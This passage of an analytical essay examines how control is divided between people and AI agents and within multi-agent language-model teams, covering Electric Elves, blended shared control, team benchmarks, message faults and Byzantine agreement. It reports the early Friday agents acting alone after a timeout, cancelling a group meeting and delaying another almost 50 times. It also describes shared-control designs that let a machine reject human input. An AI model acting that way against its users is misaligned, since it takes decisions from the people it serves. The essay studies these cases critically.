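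A time limit becomes useful when one of these conditions fails. Suppose the loss from delay starts at 1 point a minute and rises by 0.2 every minute. With *λ* = 0.5, waiting gains 2 points a minute, and the loss equals that gain after five minutes, so H(5)A is the best strategy. Silence can also lower the expected reply rate. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the person is at their desk, where *λ* is 0.5, and a 20% chance that they are away and won't reply. After about 2.8 minutes without an answer, the two possibilities are equally likely and the expected reply rate has dropped to 0.25, so the agent should act.

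From June to December 2000, Scerri and colleagues tried these ideas on themselves. Ten people in their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, which gave each of them a software agent named Friday. Friday's jobs included predicting whether its user would reach a meeting on time and, if not, telling the other attendees or postponing the meeting.

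The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user did not reply, it waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

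The second version weighed the harm of a wrong decision against the harm of waiting, and could postpone a meeting to give the user time to answer. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the team's model assigned a value of 14.8 to acting at once, −277 to asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking and then acting. Waiting indefinitely scored so low because the model assumes that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. The system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the team reports that the second version never repeated the serious mistakes. The team evaluated its own system with a small group of users, and notes that user feedback is too subjective to show that the decisions were optimal. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided that they were late.

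Under H(5)A the agent both gives control away and takes it back, so it has the authority to reassign control. Strict defenders of the human-led position should object to this even when the results are good. After users asked for more influence, Scerri and colleagues added a remedy that let them forbid Friday certain actions in certain situations. The program then looked for the best strategy within those limits. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in situations where they knew they would always answer.

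Such a limit can lower the agent's score. In the table, if the user forbids the agent to act alone and *λ* is 0.2, the agent has to wait and earns 5 points instead of 6. A person may accept losing a point to keep the decision. But if the radio is dead and no reply can come, the loss grows for as long as the agent waits. A sensible rule therefore needs a fallback for when no reply comes, such as hovering or returning to base, that people have chosen beforehand.

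*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) applies the same approach to a drone on a collision course with another aircraft. The remote pilot's commands may arrive up to ten seconds late. Tabassum and Bai's software calculates in advance how long the drone can safely wait in each situation before its onboard system takes over. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the drone used the pilot's commands 15.81% more than with the onboard system alone, and no near mid-air collisions occurred. The intruding aircraft moved according to probabilities Tabassum and Bai set, so real encounters may be more dangerous.

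### Blending the two commands

A person and a machine can also steer at the same time, without any moment of handover. In blended control, the vehicle carries out a weighted average of two commands,

*u* = *αu*ₕ + (1 − *α*)*u*ₘ,

where *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's, and *α* is the human's share, from 0 to 1. With *α* = 1 the person has full control, and with *α* = 0 the machine does. Switching between the two is the special case in which *α* takes only these values.

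Suppose a drone is flying towards a building. The person steers 30° to the left and the software 30° to the right, and either command alone would avoid the building. Averaging them equally (*α* = 0.5) sends the drone straight into it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) reports a proof that averaging can combine two safe commands into a collision, and adds that such cases can be very hard to predict. Averaging also makes responsibility harder to assign, since neither the person nor the software chose the path the drone took.

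Whoever sets *α* has the authority to reassign control from moment to moment. Designers can instead fix it in advance, as in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020). With a fixed share, the person can still prevail, but only by exaggerating their commands. If the machine steers the drone 30° right and the person wants it to turn 30° left, a person with *α* = 0.5 has to ask for 90° left.

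More often the machine calculates the shares during the task. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot's share grows when it is confident about what the user wants and close to the goal. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the machine's share,

1 − *α* = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), with *z* = *κ*(*ps* − *τ*) − *δ*.

Here *p* is the software's confidence that it has understood the person's intention, and *s* is its confidence that it can do the task. The disagreement *δ* runs from 0, when both commands point the same way, to 1, when they are opposite. The designers choose the midpoint *τ* and the steepness *κ*.

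For example, with *κ* = 10, *τ* = 0.5 and both confidences at 0.9, the machine's share is about 96% when the person and the machine agree, and drops only to 89% when the person pushes in exactly the opposite direction. A designer could make disagreement count for more by choosing a smaller *κ*, but with these settings the person has little influence when the machine is confident. Both confidences come from the machine's own models, so the person has least influence when the machine is wrong but highly confident.

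*BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the person a more direct way to take control. The human's share of control rises when the human and machine commands diverge, when the machine is uncertain, or when the person pushes harder. At the other extreme, the method in *Data-driven Koopman Operators for Model-based Shared Control of Human-Machine Systems* (Broad, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) lets the machine reject human input that fails its criteria. In two studies with 16 participants each, people did significantly better with this help than when they steered alone. Leaving the last word with people can therefore mean worse performance, at least with machines that are hard to steer. But *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that overriding users frequently and without a clear reason frustrates them and erodes their trust.

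In a blended system, the person has the last word only if some input can bring *α* all the way to 1. *SAPS* (2026), which combines a person's steering with a robot's trained program, has a takeover mode that does this by replacing the program's command with the person's. But the program regains full control as soon as the person stops steering, so someone who wants the robot to stay still needs a separate command to stop it.

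## Which arrangement does the work better

Most of the measurements so far come from ships, robots and pilots. Some comparisons are easier with language-model agents, because the same agents can repeat the same tasks under a different arrangement of control. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 do this. Their results differ, partly because the tasks differ and partly because they use the same names for different arrangements.

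### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the widest range of tasks. The April 2026 version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each made up of one model, one arrangement and one benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them). The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Within a benchmark, every configuration had the same tools, the same instructions and the same overall budget for reasoning. The five arrangements were these:

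- One agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents attempt the task without exchanging messages, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Under centralised control, an orchestrator gives out parts of the task, checks the results and repeats this for several rounds.
- Under decentralised control, every agent can message every other, and they debate in rounds until they agree.
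- In the hybrid arrangement, an orchestrator directs the work, and the other agents can also send each other some messages directly.

The table gives the share of tasks that one agent completed and the change when a team took over.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
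| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The changes are relative. Centralised control, for example, raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. Hybrid teams gained 73.1% on that benchmark and lost 39.1% on planning, the smallest loss of any team. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, a single agent completed 34.4%. Independent agents did 1.7% better and centralised teams 19.2% worse. Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

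Kim and colleagues read the agents' logs to see why financial analysis and planning came out so differently. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and covered neither in depth. A team put one agent on regulation and news, one on filings and one on operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

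According to the imitation argument, a controller with all the information can copy whatever a team does. The single agent comes closest to that controller because it keeps its whole history in one conversation, whereas an orchestrator gets only its workers' reports. Yet the single agent lost badly on financial analysis. It could have followed the three lines of research one after another, but it didn't. The proof concerns what a controller could do, and a language model may not find the best plan available to it. Kim and colleagues did not test a single agent instructed to play the three roles in turn, so the gain may come from dividing the work into roles rather than from using several agents.

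The small differences in the table deserve little weight. Each configuration attempted 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks but only 20 on the software and command-line benchmarks, where the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

### What the messages take up

A team's messages use part of its budget. Kim and colleagues measure this overhead as the number of extra turns the team takes, as a share of the single agent's 7.2 turns. A turn is one step of reasoning and its reply.

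| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

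The fifth column is calculated from the fourth. For example, centralised teams failed on 53.7% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.01.

The hybrid teams took 60% more turns than the centralised ones and completed slightly fewer tasks, though the difference in tasks completed was well within chance. Direct messages between workers therefore brought no benefit on average, although they may have helped on planning, where hybrid teams lost least.

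The comparison gives each arrangement the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, tokens being the word fragments in which developers measure a model's text. But the paper also reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for one agent and 21.5 for a centralised team. Since both succeed about equally often, the team must have used about three times as many tokens per task by this measure. The equal budget apparently excludes many of the tokens used for messages between agents, so the comparison may overstate how well the teams perform.

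The number of turns also rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fit the formula

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little budget left to reason well. Their own test of larger teams is less clear-cut. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker models, performance improved up to seven agents and then fell.

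### Two measures of how errors spread

In the paper's results, shown in the last column of the table, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. This looks like a strong argument for a controller who checks the work, but it does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often.

Kim and colleagues define two measures of amplification. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, but the average completion rates in their table give the slightly lower ratios shown above, from 0.98 to 1.18. Those averages match the first four benchmarks rather than all six. Trace-level amplification uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work errors cause as they pass through the team.

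The two numbers can't be close, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. The single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every time would have a task-level amplification of 1 / 0.534 = 1.87, and no team could reach 17.2. Extra work has no such limit. If three agents spend ten turns on an error before a fourth corrects it, the trace-level figure rises but the task-level figure doesn't change.

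The trace-level measure also predicts results poorly. In Kim and colleagues' regression, a formula that predicts success from several factors at once, error amplification had no detectable effect once the other factors were included. Oddly, independent agents score highest on a measure of failed coordination, though they don't coordinate at all. Kim and colleagues explain that each agent's mistakes go straight into the joint output unchecked.

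Counts of particular kinds of error support checking more strongly. Independent agents left out facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% for decentralised agents and 8.3% for agents under an orchestrator. Across the same three arrangements, contradictions fell from 16.8% to 11.5% and 9.1%. Most of the benefit came from having some check, whether an orchestrator or fellow agents provided it. Misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, against 1.8% in centralised teams.

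### When one agent is already good enough

The finding Kim and colleagues consider firmest is that adding agents helps little or does harm once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark. This is plausible, since a better single agent leaves fewer errors for a team to repair, while the team's messages use as many resources as before.

The evidence for the exact figure is weaker than the paper suggests. The 45% comes from dividing one number in the regression by another, and the margin of error on the first number includes zero. The regression also treats results from the same benchmark as separate pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, the term that holds up best shows only that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The 45% claim depends on a different term, which measures whether extra agents help less as the single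 agent improves, and after the correction they describe this as a directional pattern. The table also has exceptions. Decentralised teams gained 5.6% on office tasks, where one agent already managed 62.9%, and centralised teams lost 19.2% on the command line, where one agent managed only 34.4%.

The same regression picks the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held out for testing. Guessing would be right in 20% of cases, and a rule based on the model's general ability in 54%. The configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so this does not show that the regression would work on a new kind of task. A formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0% of the variation in success rates, and adding all the measures of coordination raises this only to 37.3%.

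### Fifteen settings between the two poles

Some mixture of centralised and decentralised control might do better than either alone. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for one across fifteen settings. At one end, a controller plans the whole task, picks workers and reviews what they produce. At the other, whichever agent holds the task can do it, split it or forward it to another agent. At the thirteen settings in between, a coordinator program splits the task into pieces, and each piece goes at random to the centralised or the decentralised method. All agents ran on one model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

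In the lower half of the dial, the pieces are small, and the decentralised method's share rises from almost nothing to 100%. In the upper half, the pieces are larger, and the share starts again from almost nothing. Peng and colleagues tested six cases, including mathematics competition problems (AIME) and graduate-level reasoning questions (RBench-T). MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, appears twice because the agents' stored experience came from a different benchmark in one case and from MMLU-Pro itself in the other.

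| Case | Whole task, centralised | Whole task, decentralised | Best setting in between | Share sent to the decentralised method there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | almost all |
| AIME | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | all |
| MMLU-Pro, its own experience | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 50%, tied with almost none |
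| RBench-T | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | almost none |
| SMFR (problems about two investors) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | almost none |

An intermediate setting beat both ends in five of the six cases, but that count is weak evidence. If the setting made no difference, the best of the fifteen scores would still fall on one of the thirteen middle settings in about five cases out of six. The size of the gaps is more informative. On RBench-T, the best middle setting is 17 points ahead of both ends, far more than the scores vary between runs. On AIME, by contrast, the worst run at the best setting only equalled the best run at the centralised end.

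The last column shows that few of the best settings are mixtures. In three of the five cases, the best setting sent all or almost all of the pieces to one method. It differed from the ends mainly because the coordinator split the task first. The difference is clearest in the puzzles, where the centralised method solved 21.7% when it received them whole, and 75.0% when the coordinator split them up and sent it almost all the pieces. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that mixing the methods causes the gains, and think that splitting the task may contribute.

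So the study supports a narrower claim, that breaking up a task before anyone starts helps, regardless of who does the pieces. The evidence for this comes from only one model, tested on questions with fixed answers. Stored experience also disrupted the results in ways the dial does not capture. With stored experience from the same benchmark, the decentralised method scored about 46% on whole MMLU-Pro questions in one run and 82% in the other.

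### Fixed order, free choice of role

The coordinator in these experiments decides how to divide the work. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues that capable agents should decide this for themselves, provided that someone fixes the order in which they act. Her preprint compares four protocols in detail:

| Protocol | Who chooses an agent's role | What the agent knows when it starts | Score with 8 agents | Score with 16 agents |
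|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | Its assignment | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | The agent | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | The agent | What roles the others intend to take | 0.510 | – |
| Shared | The agent | Who took which role in earlier tasks | 0.503 | – |

The sequential protocol beat full autonomy (the shared protocol) by 44% in eight-member teams running on GPT-4.1-mini. In larger teams running on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it beat the coordinator by 14%. The tasks also differed between the two comparisons. The lead over the coordinator was about 12% when the larger teams ran on two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

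Dochkina's explanation is that finished work is the most reliable information an agent can get from the others. Intentions may change, old roles may not suit the new task, and a coordinator's plan is limited by one agent's judgement. Under the shared protocol, the agents choose at the same time and several pick the same role, a collision like the one in the two-drone model.

But the sequential protocol lets agents both choose their roles and read what others have finished, whereas the coordinator assigns roles to agents that work in parallel and can't see each other's work. The 14% difference could come entirely from the reading. Testing a coordinator that assigns each role only after the previous agent has finished would separate the two explanations.

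Reading also takes time. Sixteen agents working in sequence need sixteen steps, while a group with a coordinator needs two, one to assign the work and one to do it. If a step takes 30 seconds, the sequence takes eight minutes and the coordinated group takes one. Dochkina accepts that the delay may rule out the sequential protocol for very large groups and proposes letting agents work in batches.

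Choosing their own roles did not help teams on every model. In a separate test with eight agents, teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when they chose their roles than when the roles were fixed, while teams running on GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves and that weaker ones need structure. Yet GLM-5 is also one of the models for which the sequential protocol, with free roles, beat the coordinator by 12%. Its agents seem to choose roles well enough when they can see finished work first, so a general threshold of ability does not explain both results.

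There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. A language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, gave all of them, on tasks that Dochkina had generated for the study. Such judges may favour longer answers, as she notes. In another part of the study, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689, which makes it hard to tell what earns a high score. The percentages also depend on where the scale begins. The worst possible answer scores 0.25 and the best scores 1. If the scale began at 0, the sequential protocol would lead the coordinator by 21% and full autonomy by 87% with the same answers.

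Dochkina also reports that quality held steady from 64 to 256 agents. The comparison used the simplest tasks, on which every team scored about 0.96 out of 1, and with 256 agents, nearly half chose to sit out.

### When a leader adds anything

*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, June 2026) asks when a leader improves a team's answer. It starts from the view in research on human teams that able people with clear tasks may need no leader.

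Three agents first answer a question separately, and a majority vote on these answers is the baseline. Kwak then lets the same agents either discuss freely or follow a controller, which can tell them to explore another line of reasoning, revise an answer, accept it or combine several. The controller follows one of three rules taken from theories of leadership:

- A transactional leader accepts answers that meet a standard and sends back the rest.
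- A transformational leader sets a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore.
- A situational leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree and closes it once two of the three agree.

A leader improved accuracy over the vote in only two of 36 comparisons, which covered three rules, three open-weight models and four types of question. Both involved Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where the vote was usually wrong. The situational leader reached 51.3% and the transformational leader 48.3%, compared with 43.3% for free discussion. Only the situational leader's improvement over free discussion was statistically significant.

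A short calculation shows why leaders so rarely help. Let *m* be the probability that the first vote is right, *r* the share of wrong votes that the leader repairs, and *b* the share of right votes that the leader spoils. The leader changes the team's accuracy by

(1 − *m*)*r* − *mb*,

which is positive only if *m* is less than *r*/(*r* + *b*). In the social-norm case the situational leader repaired 28.5% of the wrong votes. Given a vote that was right about 43% of the time and a final accuracy of 51.3%, it must also have spoiled about 18% of the right ones. With these rates a leader helps only if the vote is right less than about 61% of the time. On questions where the vote is right nine times in ten, the same leader would lower accuracy by about 14 points. In Kwak's other tests the situational leader intervened less and did little harm, but it also had little to repair.

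Free discussion can also correct wrong votes. On questions about which of two explanations fits a story better, agents running on Gemma 4 corrected 28.6% of their wrong votes through free discussion, but only 4.8% under the situational leader. Kwak therefore names three conditions for a leader to be worth having: the first vote is unreliable, the team can find the right answer, and undirected discussion does not already find it.

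The team met all three conditions in only one combination of model and task, so Kwak offers them as a hypothesis. The negative half of the hypothesis is better supported, because it held in the other eleven combinations. A controller that had the same instructions but used them by an arbitrary rule did no better than the vote, so the benefit came from the timing of the interventions. Kwak tested three-agent teams on short questions that did not require dividing up a long job. The leader who emerged in the groundwater task did divide one up, so Kwak's conditions may not apply there.

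### How much depends on who the controller is

A comparison between arrangements also depends on which member holds control. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested only centralised teams, but varied the model in control. A series of orchestrators directed the same seven workers, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, on 679 multi-step tasks.

The team completed 44.1% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as orchestrator, 29.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11.7% with GPT-5 and 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1. The gap between the best and worst orchestrators is larger than most of the gaps between arrangements in the study by Kim and colleagues. Centralised control would therefore have looked much weaker in a test with GPT-5 as orchestrator than in one with Gemini.

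Some of the poor orchestrators are strong at reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model that writes long chains of reasoning may overlook the workers' reports that also fill its working text. When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason less, it used about 69% fewer tokens and its rate of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. In a separate analysis of failed tasks, they attributed only 32.4% of the failures to workers and most of the rest to the orchestrator. The tools in the main experiment returned outputs that other language models had written in advance, so the results could differ with real tools.

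In Kim and colleagues' web browsing tests, by contrast, teams with strong worker models and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. The two findings fit together if browsing needs little planning and Zhu's longer tasks need a lot, but neither study varied the tasks and the positions together.

### What each study calls "hybrid"

Three of the studies, along with Kelly and colleagues' work on a robot swarm, cover arrangements that fall between central and distributed control. These arrangements have very little in common.

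| Study | What lies between the poles | Who divides the work | What moves control during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | An orchestrator whose workers can also message each other | The orchestrator | Nothing |
| Peng and colleagues | A coordinator that passes each piece to a centralised or a decentralised method | The coordinator | Chance, piece by piece |
| Dochkina | A fixed order in which each agent picks its role | Each agent, when its turn comes | The order, which the designer set |
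| Kelly and colleagues | Robots that work alone until one sees enough events to lead | Each robot, or the leader of its tree | The number of events in range |

The hybrid that Kim and colleagues test is close to plain centralised control, since the orchestrator still assigns the work and the workers only gain a way to talk to each other. Dochkina's is close to decentralised control with a queue. Her finding that hybrid control performs best therefore does not contradict their finding that it uses the most messages and gains nothing on average. An average of the two results would not describe any particular arrangement.

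The studies also report their results in different units. Kim and colleagues use relative changes in the share of tasks completed, Peng and colleagues use accuracy on questions, Dochkina uses a judge's marks, and Kelly and colleagues use waiting times in seconds. The studies also differ in their baselines and in what "decentralised" means. A "decentralised" team debates until it agrees in one study, passes the work from agent to agent in another, and chooses roles without knowing the others' choices in a third.

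### What would settle the question

In all four studies, the division of the task and the division of control change together, though in different ways, so their effects can't be separated. A better experiment would vary them separately by giving the same ready-made division of the task to one agent that plays every part in turn, to an orchestrator with workers, and to agents that choose their own parts. If all three did equally well, the gains in financial analysis would be due to the division of the task. The single agent is the most important of the three to test, because it is the cheapest to run and *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* found that it could match a team of small models.

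It would also need many more tasks. If two arrangements succeed about half the time and differ by 5 percentage points, detecting that difference reliably takes about 1,600 tasks for each arrangement, or about 600 if both attempt the same tasks and get different results on a fifth of them. Kim and colleagues had 20 to 100. The variety of tasks matters as much as the number. The claim that teams suit work that splits into separate parts rests largely on one benchmark of financial analysis, and the claim that they do worse at step-by-step work rests on one set in Minecraft.

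The budget should cover every token, including those used in messages, and the score should account for time. A team that works in parallel may finish sooner than a single agent with the same number of tokens. These benchmarks give no credit for that speed, though it matters a great deal in a flood. Reporting results at several deadlines would show where the ranking changes, as it does in the two-drone model.

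None of the four studies tests the claim that a collective should reassign its own control as conditions change. Dochkina's order and Peng's probabilities stay fixed for the whole task, and the same rule determines control throughout Kwak's study. A test would have to change the conditions partway, for instance by cutting off the orchestrator's access to some workers or by turning a task with separate parts into one with strict steps. It would then compare agents that move control in response with the best fixed arrangement and with agents that move control at random, as Martin and Barber did with their radar agents. No person could overrule the agents in any of the four studies, so they give no evidence about leaving the final decision to people.

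Newer models would be the most revealing test. Kim and colleagues expect teams to gain less as single agents improve, and the models in their study are from 2025. They also ran a few later models on the web-browsing benchmark, where their formula's predictions of the teams' success rates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Dochkina expects teams to gain more from choosing their own roles as models improve. Both could be right, because Kim and colleagues compare teams with single agents, while Dochkina compares teams that choose their own roles with directed ones. If both are right, the strongest models should do best alone on most tasks, and a leader should add less with each new generation on tasks that need several agents.

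## What happens when a member, a message or the controller fails

In those comparisons, every agent kept running and every message arrived as sent. During a flood, a drone can stop working, a message can be lost or altered, and a broken gauge can show a flooded street as dry. The damage depends on the kind of failure and on who holds control.

| What fails | Centralised control | Decentralised control |
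|---|---|---|
| A member stops | The controller can fill the gap once it notices the silence. If the controller itself stops, nobody gets orders. | The others carry on, but the missing member's task stays undone until a neighbour notices. |
| A message goes missing or arrives altered | A drone may follow an old or wrong order, and the controller may plan from an incomplete picture. | Two members may take the same task, or the group may settle on a wrong number. |
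| A member sends false information | One false report can mislead the controller, but everyone still follows one plan. A false controller misdirects everyone. | Members may hear different stories and act on different plans. |

The two-drone model gives a rough idea of how often a controller can fail and still be worth having. With a coordinator that answers in 1 minute, the pair earns 18 points, compared with an average of 16 when the drones act alone with *p* = 0.4. Suppose the coordinator fails on a share *c* of missions, and the drones then wait for orders that never come and earn nothing. The pair earns 18 × (1 − *c*) on average, which is more than 16 only if the coordinator fails on fewer than one mission in nine.

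If the drones instead set off on their own after a minute without orders, they still average 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 9 = 14.4 points on a failed mission. The coordinator is then the better choice unless it fails on more than five missions in nine. Much of the fragility of centralised control therefore comes from members not having instructions for what to do when no orders arrive. Electing a new leader, as Raft does, is another remedy.

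### Lost messages and spare paths

A lost message can do damage that nobody notices. In the averaging example, three drones in a line started with 2, 5 and 11 and settled on 6. If B misses A's first message while A still hears B, the values after one step are 2.9, 6.8 and 9.2. Their total is now 18.9 instead of 18, so all three drones settle on 6.3, with no sign that it is wrong.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tampered with the messages between language-model agents on 100 tasks, including web shopping, site administration and software repair. Their main experiment covers 15,882 faults that took effect, in teams with three arrangements:

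- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that decides.
- In the hierarchical team, a supervisor gives the worker the task, gets the evidence back, checks it and decides.
- The flat team is the sequential team with one extra link, which carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

Under these faults, the flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential teams 3.3% and the hierarchical teams 3.2%. The flat team has the same planner, verifier and deciding agent as the sequential team, so it is not leaderless despite its name. The comparison measures the value of a second path for the evidence, and is of little use for deciding whether control should be centralized.

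How much that path helped depended on where the fault occurred. When the worker's evidence never reached the verifier, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. When the request to the worker or the worker's own observations went missing, the difference was under 0.7 points, because there was nothing yet to send over the extra link. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence on its way to the verifier or supervisor, and the extra link always carried a copy from before the fault. The 53.0% that a team kept therefore reflects an experiment in which most faults occurred in the one place with a backup.

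A hierarchy with a spare path would probably do about as well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues did not test one, but their supervisor team shares the sequential team's weakness, a single route for the evidence, and succeeds at almost the same rate. In a smaller experiment, they let agents check the evidence and fetch it again if something was wrong. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded.

| What the fault hit | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, with checking and fetching | Flat, with checking and fetching |
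|---|---|---|---|
| The first delivery only | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| The first delivery and the repeat | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Every path for the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sequential team did as well as the flat one as long as some route avoided the fault, and a supervisor can just as easily ask for a second delivery. If two paths each lose one message in ten independently, both fail only once in a hundred times, but the second path adds no protection if they share a radio that fails one time in ten.

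A later chance to get the same information can also replace a spare path. In the site administration tasks, the worker reads pages repeatedly. Of 110 runs with the DeepSeek model that lost one of these observations, 82 had a later one, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later observation all failed.

### Why three members cannot cope with one liar

In this field, a member "lies" if it sends false information for any reason, whether it is a broken sensor or a hijacked drone. The most harmful liar tells different members different things. Engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that a faulty computer sending conflicting messages can keep the other two from agreeing.

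Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the result as a story about generals who agree on a plan through messengers while some of them are traitors. Members that may behave in any way at all have been known as "Byzantine" ever since. In the story, one member sends an order to the others, and a solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All honest receivers follow the same order.
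2. If the sender is honest, they follow the order it sent.

Suppose a coordinator orders two drones, A and B, either to search or to return, and any one of the three may send false messages.

- The coordinator is honest and orders both drones to search. B lies and tells A that its own order was to return. Condition 2 requires A to search.
- The coordinator lies. It orders A to search and B to return, and B truthfully tells A that its order was to return.

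A receives the same messages in both cases, "search" from the coordinator and "return" from B, so it has to search in both. By the same reasoning, B has to return whenever the coordinator orders it to. In the second case A therefore searches while B returns, which breaks condition 1. Extra rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can stay consistent with its earlier lies. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this subject, and refer readers to a rigorous proof.

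### Why four can, and how the number grows

Now a third drone, C, joins the group. The coordinator sends its order to each drone, each drone tells the other two what it received, and each then follows the majority of the three orders it has.

| Who lies | A holds | B holds | C holds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, while the coordinator orders "search" | search, search, return | search, search, return | (liar) | A and B search |
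| The coordinator, which sends "return" only to C | search, search, return | search, search, return | search, search, return | All three search |

In the first row, two correct copies outvote the false one. In the second, all the drones are honest, so they hold the same three orders and reach the same result whatever the coordinator sent. If there are more than two possible orders and all three copies differ, the drones follow a default, such as returning to base.

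With *f* liars, the number of members *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. Suppose some method let 3*f* members cope with *f* liars. Three computers could then run the method by each simulating *f* of the members. If one computer lied, at most *f* simulated members would lie, and the method would cope. But three computers can't cope with one liar, so 3*f* members are too few. Lamport and colleagues give a method that works for any larger number of members.

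Their method repeats the passing-on step for each additional liar, so the number of messages grows quickly. One order takes 9 messages among four members with one possible liar, 156 among seven members with two, and 3,609 among ten members with three. Lamport and colleagues prove that the same number of members is necessary even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

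### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to unsigned messages, which a liar can misreport when passing them on. If every message carries a signature that nobody can forge, three members can cope with one liar. In the second case above, A and B would show each other the contradictory orders the coordinator had signed. Each would then hold both orders and could apply the same rule to them.

With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of liars, whereas Pease and colleagues require 2*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. The larger number makes sense if the group also has to vote on what to do, because signatures let honest members agree on who said what but don't stop a majority of liars from winning the vote.

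Signatures do not lower the minimum group size if members can't tell a silent member from a slow one. Raft relies on any two quorums sharing a member, but a shared member that lies can vote for both candidates. Two quorums therefore have to share at least *f* + 1 members, so that at least one of them is honest. The group can't wait for more than *n* − *f* votes, because up to *f* liars may never vote, and two quorums of that size are certain to share only *n* − 2*f* members. Setting *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1 gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 again.

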